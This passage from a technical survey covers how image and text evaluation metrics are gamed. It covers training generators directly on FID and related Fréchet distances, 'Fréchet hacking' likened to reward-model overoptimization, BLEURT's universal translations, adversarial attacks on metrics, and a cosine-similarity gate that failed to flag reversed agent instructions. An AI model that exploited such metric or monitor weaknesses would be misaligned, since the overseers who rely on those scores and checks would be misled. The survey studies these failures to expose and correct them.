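But DINOv2 is one of the six encoders in FDr6, so its share of the gain proves little. Another generator, the small pMF-B, gives a rough upper limit for that share. Under DINOv2, pMF-B is 10.13 times as far from the training set as real validation images are. Its FDr6 is 13.70, much worse than SiT's, so SiT's DINOv2 ratio is probably lower than 10.13. Even if REPA had cut a ratio of 10.13 to zero, FDr6 would have fallen by only 10.13/6, or about 1.7. The actual drop was 3.0, so the other five encoders must account for a good part of it.

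Those five differ in how independent they are of DINOv2. SigLIP2 learned from captions but also by self-distillation, the technique behind DINOv2. Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-v2 learned from labels that DINOv2 never used, yet DINO features contain much of the same information. In the linear test by Van Assel and colleagues, the DINOv3 imitator predicted 21% of the variance in Inception features, about twice as much as the encoders that fill in images, although only those encoders had been trained on any labels. MAE learned to reconstruct pixels, a very different task. CLIP learned from captions alone and is probably the best check among the networks that respond mainly to what an image depicts.

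CLIP distances support the view that DINO features bring real gains. In the June 2026 study, the generator trained with the DINOv3 imitator had the best CLIP distance by a wide margin, and the second-best FID. But CLIP and DINO may miss the same flaws, such as the slight faults in texture and contour that concern Ristori and colleagues.

Whether an encoder is independent thus depends on the generator it grades. Inception-v3 is a bad check on Projected FastGAN but a reasonable one on REPA, and the reverse is true of DINOv2. A fixed panel such as FDr6 therefore doesn't test all generators equally strictly unless the evaluator leaves out the encoders used in training.

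## Training directly on the score

Developers can also train a generator on the score directly. Every step in computing FID is differentiable, so they can use backpropagation to calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel and, through the pixels, in each of the generator's parameters. Until 2026, training on FID this way was too slow or too noisy to improve a good generator.

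### Backpropagating through FID in 2020

In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) made FID fast enough to train on. On their computer, FID took about 12 seconds to compute for a batch of 128 images, mostly because of the matrix square root. But the formula needs only the trace of that root, which is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$. With 128 generated images, at most 127 of the 2,048 eigenvalues are nonzero, and they can be computed from a 128-by-128 matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Using the smaller matrix cut the time to 0.23 seconds, which saves about 13 days over 100,000 training steps.

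Adding FID to the training loss of three GANs, while keeping their discriminators, lowered the FID of all three. On CIFAR-10, SNGAN's FID fell from 21.81 to 11.48, better than the 14.73 of the newer BigGAN. The second GAN's FID fell from 15.67 to 11.03 on celebrity photographs, and the third's fell from 129.48 to 97.64 on ImageNet.

Results were worse without a discriminator. Glow, which doesn't have one, produced unrealistic artifacts when FID was part of its loss. So did SNGAN when the researchers removed its discriminator after 1,000 steps. They suspect that a discriminator learns to recognize and penalize such artifacts, which would make it a partial defence against gaming.

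Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also took a pretrained BigGAN, trained it further on FID alone, and watched how 64 of its images changed. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a dog without a head gained ears, eyes or a head. Some dogs ended up with two heads. They offer an explanation based on the FID formula. Suppose one Inception feature counts heads. The first term of FID compares only the average count, so one dog with two heads makes up for another with none. The covariance term should penalize such an uneven distribution, but did not prevent it here.

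They recommended that researchers label any generator trained on FID, since its score is no longer comparable with the scores of others.

### A large population and a small batch

Yang and colleagues solved the problem of noise in April 2026 with a method they call FD-loss. A typical training batch has at most about a thousand images, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2.1 million distinct entries. By the earlier sample-size formula, the bias for the generator with $K = 28{,}652$ would be about 28 with a batch of 1,024, although the formula is accurate only for larger samples. The generators the team wanted to improve had FIDs of about 3.

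The error also rewards the generator for producing less varied images when the loss is computed on small batches. Part of the error is the term $\sigma^2/N$ from the estimated mean, which gets smaller as the generated images vary less. This incentive probably did little harm to the GANs of 2020 because they had so much else to improve.

A larger batch would help, but backpropagating through 50,000 images at every step takes too much memory and time. FD-loss uses many images for the statistics and few for the gradient:

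1. The developer computes the mean and covariance of the real images' features once. Training uses no real images after that.
2. The generator, which developers have already trained by other means, produces 50,000 images. These supply the first estimate of the generated statistics.
3. At each training step, the generator produces a new batch of 1,024 images, and the encoder computes their features.
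4. The program combines these features with stored information about earlier batches to update the estimate.
5. It computes the Fréchet distance from the updated estimate and backpropagates through the new batch only. It treats everything from earlier batches as constant.

The stored information can take two forms. One is a queue of the most recent feature vectors, in which each new batch replaces the oldest one. The other is a running average, which needs no stored features:

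$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta\,\mu_g + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_g \leftarrow \beta\,M_g + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^\top$$

Here $M$ is the average product of each pair of features, and $\beta$, usually 0.999, is the weight of the past.

Suppose there is one feature, with a real mean of 0 and a stored mean of 1. If the new batch also has a mean of 1, the estimate stays at 1. If the new batch has a mean of 0 instead, the estimate falls to 0.999, and its squared difference from the real mean falls from 1 to 0.998. This change is tiny, but it is in the right direction, and the optimizer rescales small gradients. The stored statistics therefore determine which way the features should move, and the new batch provides images on which the generator can learn to move them.

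Yang and colleagues compared these options on pMF-B, a small model related to the one-step generator pMF-H. They trained it on Inception features for 50 epochs of 1,250 steps each.

| Source of the generated statistics | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Queue of 5,000 images | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
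| Running average, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |

Training on single batches made the generator worse, as the bias would suggest. A very long queue also harmed it, because most of the queue's features came from outdated versions of the generator. FID did not reveal this harm, since it was still far better than before training, while FDr6 had become worse.

The greater weight that the running average gives to recent images can't fully explain its success, though the researchers partly credit it. With β = 0.999, the average contribution to it is about 1,000 steps old, compared with about 240 steps in the queue of 500,000.

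### What the generators gained

With the running average, FID fell by 76% and FDr6 by 21%. The gap between these percentages is suspicious, but scores also improved under all five encoders not used in training, and the images looked better.

They looked better still when the loss used newer encoders, even though FID then got worse:

| Encoders in the loss | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
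| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception-v3 | 0.89 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID, but the samples Yang and colleagues show have better-structured objects than those produced after training on Inception. FDr6 correctly ranks the SigLIP2 version higher, although SigLIP2 is one of its six encoders, which biases the comparison in its favor.

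To combine encoders, the researchers divide each Fréchet distance by its own current value and treat the divisor as a constant. Reducing any of the distances by 1% then improves the loss by about the same amount, whatever the size of the raw distances. They adopted the version with three encoders as their standard. Training the larger pMF-H with it for 100 epochs lowered FID from 2.29 to 0.77 and FDr6 from 6.87 to 1.89.

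In a human study, seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes, about 172 each. For each vote, they saw two anonymous grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or declared a tie. One part of the study compared images from the same generator before and after training, made from the same random noise. People preferred the trained version in all three generator families. The other part compared generated images with real validation photographs. The trained pMF-H did best among the generators, but people still preferred the photographs more often.

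This is good evidence that the training brought real gains. However, all the trained generators in the study used three encoders, so the votes do not cover training on Inception alone, where gaming is more likely. Voters also could tell little about variety from nine images at a time.

Some generators changed much more than pMF did. JiT, another family in the study, normally removes noise in 50 steps, with up to 200 passes through the network. When the medium-sized JiT-L generates images in a single pass, they are unrecognizable and have an FID of 291.59. After training on three encoders for 50 epochs, its single-pass images had an FID of 0.85 and an FDr6 of 3.29, compared with 2.59 and 10.73 for the original model using all its steps. The training used no discriminator and no second generator to imitate. So a few feature averages and covariances contain enough information to train a network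 to make good pictures in one pass, at least when it has already been trained to generate images.

The reference set determines which images score well. The team also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes images from text, against two collections. Its images tended towards photorealism when the reference set was photographs from the web, and took on the style of GPT-4o's pictures when the set was 60,000 stylized images made by that model. In the second case, a lower distance means a closer match to another model's output.

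### Why generators score better than real photographs

pMF-H reached an FID of 0.72 when trained on Inception features alone, less than half the 1.68 of real validation images. Yang and colleagues describe the conflict between such scores and what people see as a paradox.

One reason is that FID measures how close a set of images is to the training set's feature mean and covariance, and other photographs need not match these perfectly. Some of the validation photographs' FID of 1.68 is sample-size error, which Chen and colleagues put at about 0.63 for generators evaluated with 50,000 images. If the error is similar for photographs, the remaining 1.05 or so reflects a lasting difference between the validation and training sets. FD-loss directly trains a generator to match the statistics FID uses to score it, so the generator can remove this kind of difference.

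Subtracting the same 0.63 from pMF-H's score leaves only about 0.09, so by this rough estimate FID has almost no room left to improve. The other generators trained on Inception are consistent with this. Nine of them, three sizes from each of three families, ended with an FID between 0.72 and 0.79. Their FDr6 ranged from 4.86 to 22.48, so FID had stopped distinguishing among generators that differed greatly under other encoders.

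The noise images in *What FID Hides* also scored better than photographs, but largely because the optimizer had fitted them to a small reference set. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so its statistics contain little random error. The trained generators probably do match the real mean and covariance better than the validation images do, and the faults people see must be mostly in what those statistics don't measure.

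Using more encoders does not remove the paradox. After training on three of them, pMF-H was closer to the training set than real photographs were under Inception-v3 (0.46 times their distance), MAE (0.35) and ConvNeXt-v2 (0.57), which was not in the loss. Under CLIP it was still 5.77 times as far away as real photographs, and this one ratio made up half of its FDr6.

### When the score improves and the images do not

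To test how far they could push the scores, Yang and colleagues also trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. Its Inception Score rose to 660, compared with 232 for real validation images (the maximum for 1,000 categories is 1,000), and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its FDr6 worsened almost fourfold, to 50.66, and the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. The team had repeatedly seen similar results in early experiments, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900.

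These settings were deliberately extreme, but the small JiT-B also showed a large gap between the scores when trained at the ordinary learning rate for its family. Training on Inception alone improved its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened its FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48.

The figures from before training are for the 50-step version and the later ones are for a single-pass version, so they don't show that training ruined the generator. JiT-L had a single-pass FDr6 of 214.75 before training, so JiT-B's single-pass images almost certainly improved a great deal. But FID misranks the finished generators. It puts the single-pass version far ahead of the 50-step version, and also ahead of a single-pass JiT-B trained on three encoders, which had an FID of 1.00 but an FDr6 of only 5.53.

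Gao and colleagues observed Fréchet hacking between two stages of a single JiT-B training run, with the Inception distance falling by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. The generator produced its images in one pass at both stages, so the number of passes can't explain the hacking. This is the clearest case of gaming during training on a Fréchet distance, and it resembles the overoptimization of reward models in language model training.

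Their explanation is that a frozen encoder always misses the same differences. Training removes the differences the encoder detects but puts little or no penalty on the rest, and changes that lower the distance can introduce new faults. The visible noise pattern that lowered FID shows that such changes exist for Inception. The training run itself is weaker evidence, since it consists of one generator and a modest rise under one other encoder. But Gao and colleagues also show conspicuous artifacts in images from JiT-L, which they trained on three encoders.

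More training did not help either. When JiT-B's training on three encoders continued past the usual 125,000 steps, its FDr6 rose from 5.53 to 7.70 and its FID from 1.00 to 1.71. Plain gaming would have kept improving FID, since FID was part of the loss. The training seems instead to have become unstable or to have improved the scores on the other two encoders at the expense of Inception, the encoder FID uses.

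### An encoder that changes during training

Gao and colleagues propose adding an encoder that does not stay frozen. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three fixed encoders and adds a trainable copy of Inception-v3. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

- The generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distances under all four encoders.
- The trainable encoder changes to increase its own Fréchet distance between real and generated images, which directs it towards differences that remain.

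Like a GAN, AdvFD has two networks trained with opposing objectives. A GAN's discriminator usually outputs a single number for each image, whereas AdvFD's encoder outputs a feature vector, and the Fréchet formula compares the means and covariances of the two sets of vectors.

The encoder has an easy way to cheat. If it multiplies all its features by 10, the Fréchet distance becomes 100 times as large, although the encoder has found no new difference. To prevent this, the method whitens the features by shifting and rescaling them so that the real images have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations:

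$$\bar\psi(x) = \Sigma_r^{-1/2}\,(\psi(x) - \mu_r)$$

In the first one-feature example, the real data had mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the generated data had mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the distance was 2. Whitening divides everything by 2, so the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the generated data have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the distance is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the encoder doubles its features, the raw distance rises from 2 to 8, but whitening divides by 4 and the distance stays at 0.5. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because the method adds a small constant to the covariance matrix and estimates the real statistics with a running average.

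Whitening was essential. Without it, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its FDr6 to 58.50, and the trainable encoder gamed its own objective by increasing the size of its features by several orders of magnitude.

With whitening, AdvFD did better than FD-loss. The last two columns give the average ratio for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used in training.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | FDr6, FD-loss | FDr6, AdvFD | Unused encoders, FD-loss | Unused encoders, AdvFD |
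|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 5.53 | 3.92 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 3.24 | 2.01 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

Under the unused encoders, the ratio fell by 29–41% for JiT but only 6–7% for pMF. During this training, JiT had to learn to generate in one step, which may have left more faults for the extra encoder to detect.

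The gains come from letting the encoder change. With the added encoder frozen, JiT-B's FID was 1.62 and its FDr6 was 11.02, both worse than with FD-loss alone. Inception-v3 worked best as the starting point, which seems odd because it is also the network that gave rise to Fréchet hacking. Gao and colleagues argue that the problem is keeping any encoder fixed. Their comparison with SigLIP and MAE as starting points was not quite equal, though, because memory limits meant they could train only small added parts of those two networks.

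Another attempted remedy added guidance from a critic that also learns during training, a technique from earlier work on fast generators. This worsened JiT-B's FID to 1.77 but improved its average under the unused encoders from 8.45 to 6.75. Adding an ordinary discriminator that judges small image patches instead improved FID to 0.90 but slightly worsened the average to 8.90. If the discriminator in the 2020 experiments did protect against artifacts, this result suggests that not every discriminator does.

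AdvFD was tested only on ImageNet generation at 256 by 256 pixels, and it needs extra computation during training. Its results also depend on how much weight the changing encoder gets. Doubling the best weight for JiT-B raised FDr6 from 3.92 to 5.46, hardly better than without the method. More fundamentally, the encoder is trained to detect any difference that increases the distance, including differences that people can't see. The evidence that the images improved is limited to Fréchet distances and sample pictures, with no human study like the one for FD-loss. As measured by the unused encoders, even the best generator in the table is 2.5 times as far from the training set as real photographs are.

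### Tokens, decoders and rewards

By October 2026, Zhang, Lin and colleagues had extended training on Fréchet distances to generators that build an image from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence from words (*Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy*, 2026). This had not been possible before because selecting a single token blocks the gradient. Their method produces the image from the selected tokens but computes the gradient as if it had used a mixture of tokens weighted by probability. Across eight generators, FID fell by an average of 41.4% and FDr6 by an average of 52.0%. The researchers warn that FDr6 is not an independent test here, because three of its six encoders were used in the training loss.

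In *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained only the decoder, the network that turns the generator's compressed output into pixels. One epoch lowered FDr6 by 34% to 60% for eleven generators. The best result came from VAR-d24, a token-based generator. Training its generator on Fréchet distances lowered its FDr6 from 6.79 to 2.65, and training the decoder then lowered it to 1.67. More than four fifths of that last drop came from MAE, one of the encoders in the loss.

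The decoder receives the same compressed image as before, so it mostly changes texture and fine detail. It may have real faults to repair, because developers train decoders on compressed photographs and then use them on generated input that looks somewhat different. When Fang and colleagues trained the decoders of generators that had already gone through such training, the distances under DINOv2 and CLIP improved in all eleven cases, but the distance under ConvNeXt-v2 got worse in nine. They had not optimized any of these three distances. The trained decoders also reproduced real photographs less accurately. Without a human study, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement a viewer would notice.

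FID can even serve as a reward for single images. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) scores each image by how FID would change if images like it became slightly more common. With one feature, an image whose value differs from the generated mean by $u$ gets the reward

$$r = -2(\mu_g-\mu_r)\,u - \left(1-\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g}\right)(u^2-\sigma_g^2).$$

In the earlier example, the generated values are too high on average and vary too little. An image with the value −1 is 2 below the generated mean of 1 and gets a reward of 4 + 3 = 7, because it would correct both errors. An image with the value 1 gets a reward of −1, because it would reduce the variety further. Reinforcement learning can use such rewards when no gradient reaches the system being trained. In this work, the image generator itself stays frozen.

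## Embedding similarity and learned metrics for text

Text metrics usually score one output at a time, so a system can game them by producing sentences that the metric overrates. To game FID, it must match statistics across thousands of outputs. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a word, so developers generate several candidates and either keep the one that scores best or train the model to produce more like it.

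### BERTScore

BERTScore matches every word of one sentence with the most similar word of the other. Let $x_i$ be the embeddings of the reference's words and $y_j$ those of the candidate's words, all scaled to length 1 so that their product is the cosine. Recall $R$ averages the best matches over the reference's words, precision $P$ averages them over the candidate's words, and $F$ combines the two:

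$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "imported cars", the candidate is "cheap foreign cars", and the cosines are as follows:

| | cheap | foreign | cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| imported | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| cars | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The best match for "imported" is "foreign" (0.8), and the best match for "cars" is "cars" (0.9), so recall is 0.85. Precision also includes "cheap", whose best match is 0.5, so precision is 2.2/3, or 0.73. $F$ is 0.79.

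Raw scores fall in a narrow range, because even unrelated words have fairly similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. With $b = 0.6$, the example would score 0.47. A raw score means little by itself, and readers who don't know about the narrow range can misjudge it. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who distrusted BERTScore because a nonsensical output had scored 0.74.

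The formula also suggests why reversing a sentence's meaning can lower its score only slightly. Suppose a candidate repeats a ten-word reference with "not" added. If the other embeddings stayed the same and the best match for "not" had a similarity of 0.5, precision would be 10.5/11 and $F$ would be 0.98. A faithful paraphrase whose words matched at 0.85 would score lower. In a real encoder, "not" also shifts the embeddings of the words around it, so the actual drop has to be measured.

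### COMET, BLEURT and CLIPScore

BERTScore's formula is fixed, whereas COMET and BLEURT are regression metrics, which learn from human ratings.

COMET, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), embeds the source sentence $s$, the translation $h$ and the reference $r$ separately with a multilingual encoder. In its main version, a small network receives $h$ and $r$, the entry-by-entry products of $h$ with $s$ and with $r$, and the absolute differences $|h-s|$ and $|h-r|$. Training minimizes the squared error between the network's output and the human score. Another version learns from pairs in which raters judged one translation better. On such pairs for English–German, it ranked the better translation higher about 71% of the time, compared with 68% for BERTScore and 62% for BLEU. CometKiwi, a later relative, scores translations without a reference, which is called quality estimation.

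BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses a BERT network to read the candidate and the reference together, rather than comparing separate sentence embeddings, and a final linear layer turns one summary vector into a rating. Because human ratings are scarce, Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences to predict several automatic signals, including BLEU and BERTScore, so BLEURT partly imitates older metrics. They also warn that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019. Optimizing text against the metric makes this problem worse, since it can produce text unlike anything the raters saw.

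CLIPScore grades a caption against an image without any reference caption. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, embed the image as $v$ and the caption as $c$ with CLIP, whose image and text embeddings share one space, and compute

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c,v),\, 0).$$

CLIPScore multiplies cosines by 2.5 to stretch the scores, because the observed cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. It matched a set of expert ratings more closely than metrics that used four or five reference captions did. Another test compared correct captions with copies in which one noun had been swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time.

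### What a cosine misses

Developers also use the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two whole texts to decide whether the texts mean the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a component that compares an AI agent's rewritten instruction with the original and is supposed to raise an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm for any of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the pair's cosine was 0.9608.

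A stricter threshold would not have separated the broken rewrites from the faithful ones, because their scores overlapped. The broken rewrites had cosines between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones had cosines between 0.869 and 0.993. Changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" becoming "should") were the hardest to detect. In the separately written half of the test, a rewrite with a changed quantity scored as less similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did in only 7% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. For negation, the figure was 44%.

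Cosine similarity responds strongly to wording. Reversing a sentence's meaning takes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them, so the reversal can score closer to the original. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a small example with the sentence encoder SONAR. Two long sentences that differed only in "may" and "may very well" had a cosine of 0.96. When one of them was negated, the cosine was 0.98. Standard embedding tests may have encouraged this, since *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) observes that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

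Some embeddings do contain information about negation, however. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. The two best of nine encoder configurations then told them apart with 79% to 90% accuracy in pairwise comparisons, although the configuration in the examined component stayed near chance. For the better encoders, then, differences in wording mask the signal from negation. Frias's sets are small, with ten pairs in each condition, and come from one project.

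Some tools grade answers by embedding similarity. The default grader in the LlamaIndex library accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. A system that learned to imitate the wording of reference answers could pass while getting the facts wrong.

Training a metric on human ratings doesn't entirely remove such gaps. In 2022, Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich found that COMET is insensitive to errors in numbers and named entities, so a translation can give the wrong date or person and still score almost as well.

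### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested what happens when a translation model trains on a metric. They first trained models in the ordinary way for six language directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. Then they continued with minimum risk training, which minimizes

$$\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y, y),$$

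where $P(\hat y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of translating $x$ as $\hat y$, and the loss $\Delta$ is low when the metric scores $\hat y$ highly against the reference $y$. Suppose the model has two candidates with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and scores 0.6 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.69, and equal probabilities would raise it to 0.75, so training shifts probability to the second candidate. Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per sentence and stopped at the point where the trained metric was highest.

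The table shows how the scores changed for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative. BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and UniTE is a regression metric like COMET.

| Metric used in training | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
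| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −79.8% | −574% |

After training on BLEURT, the model largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" ("helphelpful"). A version that differed by one capital letter accounted for another 386. The review is a universal translation, meaning a text that scores well regardless of the reference. Its BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The model trained on BARTScore for German to English learned a different exploit, often repeating "Mallorca!" over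 and over.

The German models learned translation from WMT14 data, which contain many hotel reviews, so such sentences were easy to generate. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data also explain why it fails to penalize them, but they did not test this by retraining the metric. BLEURT held up better for translation into English, where training on it left the other metrics fairly steady and, for Chinese to English, raised COMET by 12%.

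Training on BERTScore, COMET or UniTE caused no collapse. This makes sense for BERTScore, since the words of an unrelated reference have no good matches in a hotel review. But training raised BERTScore by less than 1%, so it had hardly exploited the metric. For COMET and UniTE, the drop in BLEU could mean freer wording or worse translations, and there was no human evaluation to tell which. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw they all share.

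Two proposed remedies bring individual words back into the objective. The first mixes the metric's loss with the ordinary loss for predicting each word of the reference, and it worked best with a metric weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The second trains on two metrics at once. With BLEURT plus BERTScore, the repeated reviews disappeared, and COMET and UniTE scores rose substantially. BLEURT plus COMET also prevented the collapse, although both are regression metrics.

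### Attacks that lower a score

A universal translation receives a high score when it should receive a low one, but a metric can also penalize a nearly harmless change too severely. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this second fault in 19,000 German-to-English translations from three years of a translation competition. They altered the translations with four automatic methods, which had to keep the text about as fluent, as measured by a language model. An attack qualified if the metric's score fell by more than one standard deviation of its scores on the original translations.

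| Method | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, insert or merge words (CLARE) | 99–99% | 99–100% | 20–21% |
| Substitute words (genetic search) | 71–76% | 75–80% | 12% |
| Delete words | 38–44% | 31–34% | 50–53% |
| Alter characters | 7–11% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

The ranges cover the three years. These rates measure how often a method found a qualifying change, but a changed translation may deserve a lower score. Leiter and colleagues raised this objection to automatic attacks in general, because their own experiments showed that such attacks often change the meaning. Huang and Baldwin therefore had people rate 2,800 of the altered translations and their originals. The metrics fell significantly more than the human ratings in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, year and method. For example, when "just a large pot" became "just a large casserole", the COMET score fell by 2.4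 standard deviations and the human rating by about 1.

This is consistent with the finding that changing a word barely affects cosine similarity, because real translations often have similar scores, and a small change in the raw score can move a translation several places in a ranking. Such attacks don't help a developer who wants to inflate a score. They affect development indirectly, since a metric that overpenalizes harmless wording steers systems away from that wording and can put a good rival system at a disadvantage.

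### Metric interference

The failures in Yan and colleagues' experiment would be obvious to anyone reading the output. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied a less visible problem. They call it metric interference, and it occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it. It is the text counterpart of the shared encoders behind some image generators.

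Interference is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs. A common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates a pool of translations, scores each one using the others as references, and keeps the one with the best expected score. Interference is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights because developers used it to filter the training data or tune the model.

To study direct interference, Pombal and colleagues generated pools of 20 translations from English to Chinese. The table compares the translations chosen from these pools with those from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. chrF counts matching character sequences, and MetricX is another regression metric, where lower scores are better.

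| How the system chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 | 1.40 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 1.30 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 | 1.29 |

COMET and BLEURT each rose by more than a point when used for selection. A COMET gain of this size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Here, however, both text-matching metrics fell by several points, and COMET and BLEURT each fell slightly when the other was used for selection. Two language models used as judges were affected in the same way.

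Averages hide part of the distortion, so the researchers also looked at individual sentences. They compared COMET selection with an improvement that involved no metric, replacing the model with one ten times as large. Many more sentences rose in COMET but fell in chrF after selection than after the change of model. Even where chrF stayed the same, selection raised COMET by almost 2 points on average. BLEURT selection distorted COMET's relation to chrF in the same direction, though less strongly.

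Selecting translations with one metric can also inflate the scores they get from another. Suppose a COMET score is the sum of the translation's quality, an error that BLEURT shares, and an error unique to COMET, and that the three are independent with equal variance. If the selected translations score 3 points above average on COMET, each part contributes 1 point on average. BLEURT includes the quality and the shared error, so it rises by 2 points, although quality has risen by only 1. Shared errors are plausible because most regression metrics learn from similar ratings and use similar encoders. In the 2024 WMT translation competition, automatic metrics ranked a system that selected its output with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluators did not rank it first in all of them.

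Filtering data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples that a metric picked from 10 million. Each of the three filters gave the best score on its own metric, but most of the other metrics improved too. Filtering with CometKiwi gave a BLEU score of 26.2, compared with 21.7 for randomly chosen examples. Much of this gain is probably real, and interference mainly makes it hard to say which filter is best.

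### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, estimates what the interfering metric would have scored without interference:

1. It collects translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection, and scores them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict the COMET score of each translation from the other scores.
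3. For the system that did use COMET, the evaluator computes the other metrics and replaces the COMET score with the forest's prediction.

If a translation has ordinary chrF and MetricX scores but an exceptional COMET score, the prediction will also be ordinary. The method needs no human ratings, but related metrics are inflated too, so the prediction retains part of the bias.

The correction improved results only slightly in the main test, on the 2024 competition. The researchers measured how well each metric agreed with people, in both ranking and confidence, on pairs of systems that included the one using COMET. Agreement was 0.8278 with the correction and 0.8277 with plain COMET. On pairs of strong systems, which are harder to tell apart, it was 0.685 with the correction and 0.678 with plain COMET. Overall agreement rose to 0.866 when the researchers used only reference-based metrics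 as inputs and trained the forest on all the other systems, but they found this configuration by comparing variants on the same test.

The baseline metrics XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi did no better than COMET at ranking the system built using COMET. Switching to one of them would therefore not have helped in this case, although researchers often recommend evaluating with a metric that was not used in selection.

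### Choosing among 1,024 translations

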